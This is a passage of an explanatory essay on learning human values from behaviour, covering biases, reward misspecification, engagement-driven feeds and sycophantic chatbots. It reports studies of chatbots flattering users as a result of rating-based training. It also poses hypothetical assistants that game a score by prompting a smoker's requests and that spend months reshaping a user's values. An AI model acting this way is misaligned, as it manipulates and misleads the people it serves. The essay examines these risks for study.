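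The 54 percent had a margin of error of 7 points, so most people might in fact answer doughnuts. But many participants did not assume that the most frequent choice was the preferred one. Agreement with people is also an imperfect test, because the program could share their mistaken ideas about temptation. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

### Learning the mistakes from data

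This method requires the researcher to choose which mistakes to model, and a wrong choice can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that instead attributed the missed deadline to present bias might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

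Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network to learn how a person plans. Because any goal can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, they had to make assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some goals are known.** The network learns the person's planning errors from tasks where the researcher knows the goal, then uses them to infer goals elsewhere.
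- **The person is nearly rational.** The network first learns to plan perfectly, then adjusts its planning and its estimate of the goals together to fit the person's behaviour.

The researchers tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid. Some planned perfectly, while others had present bias, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of them also chose with some randomness. The researchers then measured how much reward an assistant would earn for each person by pursuing the inferred goals.

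On average, the version with known goals earned 90 percent of the possible reward, and the near-rational version earned 86 percent. The same network earned 80 percent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67 percent when it assumed perfect planning. Learning the mistakes therefore helped, but using the network also reduced accuracy. The next table shows by how much, for only the simulated people who planned perfectly.

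| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning calculation | 26% | 98% |
| Network that starts out near-rational | 64% | 89% |
| Network without that starting point | 72% | 3% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for people whose choices are noisy, since the exact calculation averaged only 72 percent across all the simulated people.

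The last row matters more for value learning because it shows that the network that best predicted what people would do was almost useless for working out what they wanted. Prediction scores were low partly because several moves were often equally good, but this doesn't explain why the best predictor did so badly at inferring people's goals.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer often learns more from someone who makes mistakes than from someone who makes none, if the observer models the mistakes correctly.

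In one of their simulations, a driver merges into traffic. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges the same way however much she cares about speed, so her driving doesn't reveal that preference. If she is short-sighted and cares a lot about speed, she tries to overtake by driving off the road, and this mistake does reveal it.

The observer had to choose among four possible preferences, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25 percent. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer still typically gave it 25 percent. The typical probability was 44 percent for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 50 percent for those who planned three.

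Alice's walk is informative for the same reason. Someone without present bias who preferred the café would go there whether she liked doughnuts a little or not at all. Alice gives in, which shows that doughnuts appeal to her and roughly how much.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of error in small random environments. For seven of them, at least one strength of the error revealed more than perfect rationality did. This result takes each error at its most helpful strength, so it doesn't mean that most mistakes help.

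The benefit also disappears if the model is wrong. An observer who treated systematic mistakes as Boltzmann noise could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who thinks she has seen both will conclude that the larger one is hardly better.

Chan and colleagues found that observers given the kind of mistake but not its strength usually did better than observers that assumed Boltzmann rationality. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it.

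### How accurate does the model have to be?

These three papers raised the question of whether a nearly correct model of a person is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that in the worst case it isn't. Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

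Suppose a woman must walk to a café before she can eat there, and her discount factor is 0.9. An observer assumes it is 0.91 and finds rewards that fit her behaviour perfectly under that assumption.

| | Her real rewards | Rewards the observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | −2 | −907.5 |
| Eating there | 5 | 1,000 |
| Leaving without eating | 0 | 995 |

Her real rewards make the trip worth −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. The inferred rewards give the same value with the wrong discount factor, because −907.5 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 2.5. But with her real discount factor, the inferred rewards make the trip worth −907.5 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −7.5, so an assistant that used them would keep her at home.

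The example combines a small error in the model with reward shaping, which already allowed many rewards to fit the same behaviour. Errors in the observer's beliefs about what actions lead to can be just as harmful.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If Ann punishes a cheat 50.25 percent of the time and β is 1, punishing is worth 0.01 more to her than keeping her money. An observer who records 49.75 percent would infer the opposite preference. This mistake would do her little harm, since she hardly cares either way.

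The café example depends on rewards of about 1,000 for an ordinary meal. If the observer knew that no reward was larger than 10, changing the discount factor by 0.01 could change the value of the trip by at most 0.1.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they proved that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour, so halving the error in the model halves this limit. The proof assumes that only one reward fits best, which rules out the ambiguity in the café example. It also assumes that choices respond to rewards in a regular way. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla.

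Hong and colleagues tested this with 10 people who played a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made their model more like the players' behaviour, it estimated more accurately where the players were trying to land. But the model only had to infer the position of the landing pad. Working out whether someone wants revenge is much harder, because the observer doesn't know in advance which goals are possible.

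### Correcting for a known bias

An observer who knows that someone has present bias, and how strong it is, still has to know whether the person foresees it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step and brings a benefit of 30 at the step after that. If k is 1, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

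A naive person buys the gym membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise and doesn't buy it. A resolute person buys it and sticks to the original plan of exercising. All three have the same reward function and the same bias.

Even an observer who knows all this may be unable to tell what the person would do without the bias. Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly every environment, some pairs of reward functions lead to the same behaviour in someone with present bias but to different behaviour in someone without it.

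The smoker shows why. Suppose the observer knows that b is 0.6 and that smoking on Tuesday beats abstaining by 0.8. At least two pairs of rewards fit:

| Value of the cigarette now, and the next day | Tuesday's score | Sunday's score | Value without present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, then −7 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2 |
| 1.4, then −1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

If the first row is right, he would be better off abstaining, and if the second is right, he would be better off smoking. He behaves the same way on Tuesday in both cases, but on Sunday he plans to abstain only in the first. To correct for present bias, the observer therefore needs to see decisions made both when the temptation is near and when it is further off.

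### Giving one person several rewards

Other researchers no longer assume that one reward function explains everything a person or animal does. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) draws on earlier work, including a 2011 method for learning several intentions and later methods for studying animals whose rewards switch.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes rewards as a fixed set of features whose weights change over time. A mouse might care mostly about water in the morning and about exploring in the afternoon. The researchers tested their method on simulations with known rewards, then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. They checked the inferred rewards only in settings with a limited number of distinct positions, because the calculation is intractable for continuous movement.

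Models like these can fit better than a single reward when someone behaves differently in the same situation at different times. Suppose the smoker smokes on 1 of 10 calm days and 8 of 10 days with cravings. If β is 1 and smoking is the only choice that matters, the inferred rewards are:

| Model | Chance that he smokes | Reward for smoking, compared with abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for all days | 45% | −0.20 |
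| Calm days | 10% | −2.20 |
| Days with cravings | 80% | 1.39 |

The model with two rewards makes his record about 250 times as probable as the model with one. The single reward suggests he is almost indifferent, which isn't true on either kind of day. Real methods often also have to infer when the switches happen, which makes it easier to fit coincidences, so researchers should check whether the model also predicts new behaviour.

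Even if the two rewards fit well, they don't show which one an assistant should act on. Their average, weighted by the number of days, is −0.41, so the assistant would help him abstain. If his addiction worsened until he had cravings on 8 days out of 10, the average would rise to 0.67, and the assistant would fetch his cigarettes.

Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants to imitate behaviour doesn't need the true reward, as long as the inferred one helps them do so. For imitation, the model that fits the behaviour more closely is better. But the network in Shah's experiment shows that a model can predict actions well and still be a bad guide to what people want.

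### Telling an urge from a value

Evans's method could help most with the smoker, if the observer can see how he prepares for temptation. If he takes a longer route home to avoid the tobacconist, as Beth avoided the doughnuts, he probably expects an urge that he doesn't want to act on. An observer who saw only his purchases would miss this.

The same method could test whether Ann punishes cheats because she wrongly expects to feel better, since correcting that belief should make her stop. If she continues, she may value their loss for its own sake, or anger may be driving her. Asking a friend to hold her money until she calms down would suggest she sees her anger as an urge to resist.

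Detours are harder to interpret when duty is involved. Suppose the promise-keeper crosses the street to avoid a friend who might ask for help. A program that models only temptation could infer that helping is an urge she wants to resist, when she may be avoiding a duty she accepts. Whether she makes promises she could easily avoid would be more informative, since a promise, like a detour, restricts what she can do later.

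Shah's version with known goals needs a different kind of evidence. After someone insults Ann, a researcher could give her a task in which she can only earn money, not hurt anyone. If she plans as well as usual, anger probably doesn't impair her planning in general, which makes it a little more likely that revenge is a goal. But anger might still distort her choices about the person who insulted her. Similarly, a smoker's patience with money may reveal little about his cravings, which affect his choices about cigarettes in particular. A promise-keeper who plans well in such tasks probably isn't just bad at pursuing her own interests, though she could still overrate her duties.

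A switching model could separate Ann's angry days from her calm ones, and the smoker's cravings from his calmer moods, if it had records of insults, cigarette cues or the time since the last cigarette. It would help little with someone who keeps her promises in every mood. Her steadiness would be some evidence that she isn't acting on a passing urge, although guilt instilled in childhood can be just as steady.

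Advance planning is the most useful extra evidence for telling urges from values, but only if the observer already trusts plans more than choices made in the moment. If Ann pays on a calm Sunday for the chance to punish the cheat on Tuesday, that observer should treat her revenge as something she values.

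## Which objective an AI system should learn

A system that could predict the smoker perfectly would foresee that he will plan on Sunday to refuse Tuesday's cigarette and then smoke it. It might also predict that he smokes when his lighter is on the table and abstains when it is in a drawer. Even with these predictions, the designers have to give the system an objective to determine where it should put the lighter.

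### Four targets

The designers could have the system pursue what people choose, what makes them happy, what they would choose on reflection, or what they value and owe to others. The table shows what an assistant with each objective would probably do.

| Target | The avenger | The smoker on Tuesday | The promise-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they choose | Pay the £10 for her | Fetch the cigarette | Help her get to her friend's house |
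| What makes them happy | Steer her away from punishing | Keep the cigarettes away | Take her to the seaside |
| What they would choose on reflection | Ask her again when she is calm | Hold him to Sunday's plan | Help her get to her friend's house |
| What they value and owe | Punish no more than the cheat deserves | Help him stop, by means he accepts | Help her keep her word, unless her friend lets her off |

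What people choose and what makes them happy differ most when they want revenge. Students in Carlsmith's study felt better if they never learned that they could punish someone who had cheated, so an assistant that maximised the mood of a person seeking revenge might hide the option from her. She would probably resent this if she found out.

An assistant that maximised the smoker's happiness and one that followed his considered judgement would both refuse to fetch him a cigarette that did him more harm than good. If he enjoyed it enough to outweigh the harm but still disapproved of smoking, only the assistant that maximised his happiness would fetch it.

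The promise-keeper should go to her friend's house under every target except happiness. But the other targets could lead to different advice if she thought it over calmly and decided to go to the seaside after all. An assistant that followed her considered choice would help her pack, while one that took account of her obligations would point out that her friend is relying on her and suggest that she ask to postpone the move.

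Fulfilling people's choices is not a neutral objective, because an assistant can influence the choices it fulfils. Suppose the designers score it by how many of a smoker's requests it meets. It will score higher if he asks for more, so it puts a lighter on the table to prompt him to ask for cigarettes, then fetches them when he does. He gets what he chose every time, and better predictions of his choices only make the assistant more effective at prompting his requests.

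### When more use means less benefit

Companies that run online feeds often choose content by what users click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away, so a host who only wants to please the guest can still make things worse. The paper's model also assumes a platform that wants to benefit its users but sees only how long they stay.

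Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is still interested, and after each item the reflective self stays interested with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

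On average, she wants to see 1/(1 − q) items, and gains v − W from each. She then scrolls through another p/(1 − p) items on impulse, losing W each time. This gives:

benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform raises p by making its content more "moreish".

| p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
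|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it foresees the scrolling. When p is 0.9, a visit would leave her 4 worse off, so she doesn't go. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the platform can change only p, the value that keeps users longest gives them no benefit. Raising p lengthens every visit, so the platform keeps raising it until users are about to quit. The platform would see use climb steadily until people abruptly deleted their accounts.

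Longer visits can also mean that she benefits more. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.9, she again views 10 items, but now gains 10. A platform that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell this case from the one in which she gains nothing. Some moreishness can also benefit her. If more moreish items are also more valuable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero only if the platform keeps raising p.

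Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own. That seems right for someone who deletes an app because she can't stop using it, but more doubtful for someone whose upbringing makes her feel guilty about any idle hour.

### Flattering chatbots

Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings face a similar problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the updated model was too flattering. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

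Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show a related pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users sent personal messages that the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, so the data don't show how often people approved of something that hurt them.

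Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

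It is less clear that the flattering version served them worse. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people giving in to criticism. No one established who was at fault in these conflicts, either. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Flattery had larger effects there. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

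In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot without labels. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one, often because it was easy to talk to or seemed to understand them best. In a separate study, 1,364 people either used one of the three versions every other day for three weeks or used none. Users of the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Because the two studies had different participants, they don't show that the people who preferred flattery were the ones it harmed.

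Sometimes people don't notice when flattery harms their work. Bo and colleagues had 24 students debug two machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference between them. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that helped more.

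Other results are less worrying. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. In tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the most flattering version 9 percent. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails they were writing. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the researchers detected no difference in the quality of the finished emails. The flattering versions were rated no better than the ordinary one.

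Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that flattering advice can still be useful. Their 1,500 participants made decisions across 30 tasks, including saving, giving and forecasting. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured what the person already leaned towards. The gap between people with opposite leanings still shrank by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although it should have widened if people had simply followed the flattery. People also did better on questions with a correct answer. A more flattering version of the chatbot removed most of this convergence, and people liked that version slightly less.

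In the last two studies, people didn't want more flattery than they already got, but their ratings could still keep flattery at its present level. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

People ask for something different when they are asked to describe the AI they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed such descriptions from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. A developer who followed these statements instead of ratings would still have to decide which kind of truthfulness to provide.

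### Learning preferences from behaviour

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what these are and learn about them from what people do. By preferences he means how people would rank whole futures, rather than what they choose at a given moment. He also expects the machine to allow for people's mistakes, so it needn't conclude from one cigarette that a smoker really wants to smoke.

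Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to ask before it acts. If it can't tell whether the avenger wants revenge or is only angry, it can suggest that she sleep on it, since a short delay would do her little harm either way. But watching her for longer may not settle which it is, so at some point the designers have to supply a normative assumption about which choices to treat as mistakes. A machine that treats her anger as a mistake will overrule her for her own good, which many people would call paternalism, while one that treats everything people do as a preference will help the smoker keep smoking.

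Russell is sympathetic to John Harsanyi's view that a wish for others to suffer should be given no weight. That may be a good rule, but the machine couldn't have learned it by watching the avenger.

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that any goal fits any behaviour, suggested in a 2019 research agenda that a system should start from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons people make between imagined situations that differ in only a few ways. The smoker might think "a cigarette would be lovely now" and also "I'd be healthier without it". The system would collect many such comparisons, weight them, and combine them into one utility function. When comparisons conflict, it would use the person's preferences about their own preferences.

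Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 4 and his concern for his health a weight of 3. Compared directly, these weights favour smoking. If he also wishes that he cared less about cigarettes, and the system therefore halves the weight of the craving, they favour abstaining by 3 to 2. But nothing in his psychology determines how large the reduction should be. If the system had reduced the craving's weight by only a tenth, to 3.6, the weights would still have favoured smoking.

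Armstrong accepts that the method involves choices like this and aims for a result that is good enough rather than uniquely correct. People can also be wrong about their own desires, as Emily was when she dismissed her restlessness with chemistry.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

Anyone who corrects for people's mistakes to find out what they really want assumes that they would have definite preferences without those mistakes. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They think many of their colleagues picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

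They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, he might find whichever is at the front more appealing, without making any error in logic. So there may be no fact about which he really prefers. Similarly, a smoker who made no errors might still want a cigarette whenever he saw his lighter.

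Any system that aims at what people would choose on reflection has to specify what they would know when choosing. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that the idea of a fully informed preference leaves open what counts as full information. A fully informed smoker would know the risk of cancer, but he might also need to remember exactly what a craving feels like, and whether he would choose to smoke could depend on that memory. Designers who say they are following his considered preferences may be choosing the conditions that produce the answer they like.

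An assistant can correct some mistakes without assuming that people have an inner rational self, though. If someone expects revenge to cheer her up, the assistant can tell her about Carlsmith's evidence against that belief and let her decide, without knowing what a perfectly rational version of her would want.

Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, without judging whether they want the right things. This avoids paternalism, but someone who sells tobacco or runs a feed that keeps people wanting more could say they already do this.

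### Roles, reasons and changing preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question three assumptions, as summarised by Smart and colleagues: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI to preference data makes it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as assistant or tutor, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those norms.

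Good human assistants already work somewhat like this when they remind an employer of a promise without first calculating whether keeping it is best for her. The norms for an AI assistant might allow it to send the avenger's complaint but not to help her harass the cheat. The norms might also let the smoker lock his cigarettes away on Sunday and unlock them only after a day's notice.

However, somebody has to write these norms, and people disagree about them, as they do about truthfulness. A majority could agree on rules that the smoker finds intrusive. A general-purpose chatbot's role is also hard to define, since people use the same one as a tutor, an accountant and a friend. A friend may say nothing about a cigarette that a doctor should mention. Even with norms, an assistant still has to learn preferences, because it can't help the smoker stop unless it knows he wants to.

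Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, want systems to represent the reasons behind people's preferences. A preference ordering shows that the promise-keeper ranks helping above the seaside, but not that her reason is her friend's trust in her. A system that represented this reason could predict that she would also hate to be late, and would happily go to the seaside if her friend cancelled the move. Edelman and colleagues call such representations "thick models of value", and hope to use them to tell lasting values from addictions and passing fads. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy, not about living as long as possible.

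They describe these models as "still mostly theoretical". The models would also need a rule about what counts as a value. If the designers exclude revenge, the avenger cannot add it back. If they accept any reason a person sincerely gives, "he deserved it" and "I needed a cigarette" both qualify.

The proposals so far largely treat what people want or value as something for a system to find and respect. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined alignment as a continuing process between people and machines. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly by using AI, so designers should also ask how a system changes what its users want.

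Ibrahim's three-week study provides some evidence for this. People would usually rather take personal problems to friends and family than to AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. A system that learned the flattered users' preferences at the end of the study would find more demand for its advice, partly because they had been flattered.

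Kanwal and Tran want AI to influence preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, and without manipulating them. But a system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they endorse. Suppose an assistant spends months persuading the promise-keeper that she owes her friends very little. She then goes to the seaside, enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed helping, and still approves of her choice on reflection. Although her friend is left to carry the boxes alone, the assistant has given her what she chose, what made her happy and what she endorsed.
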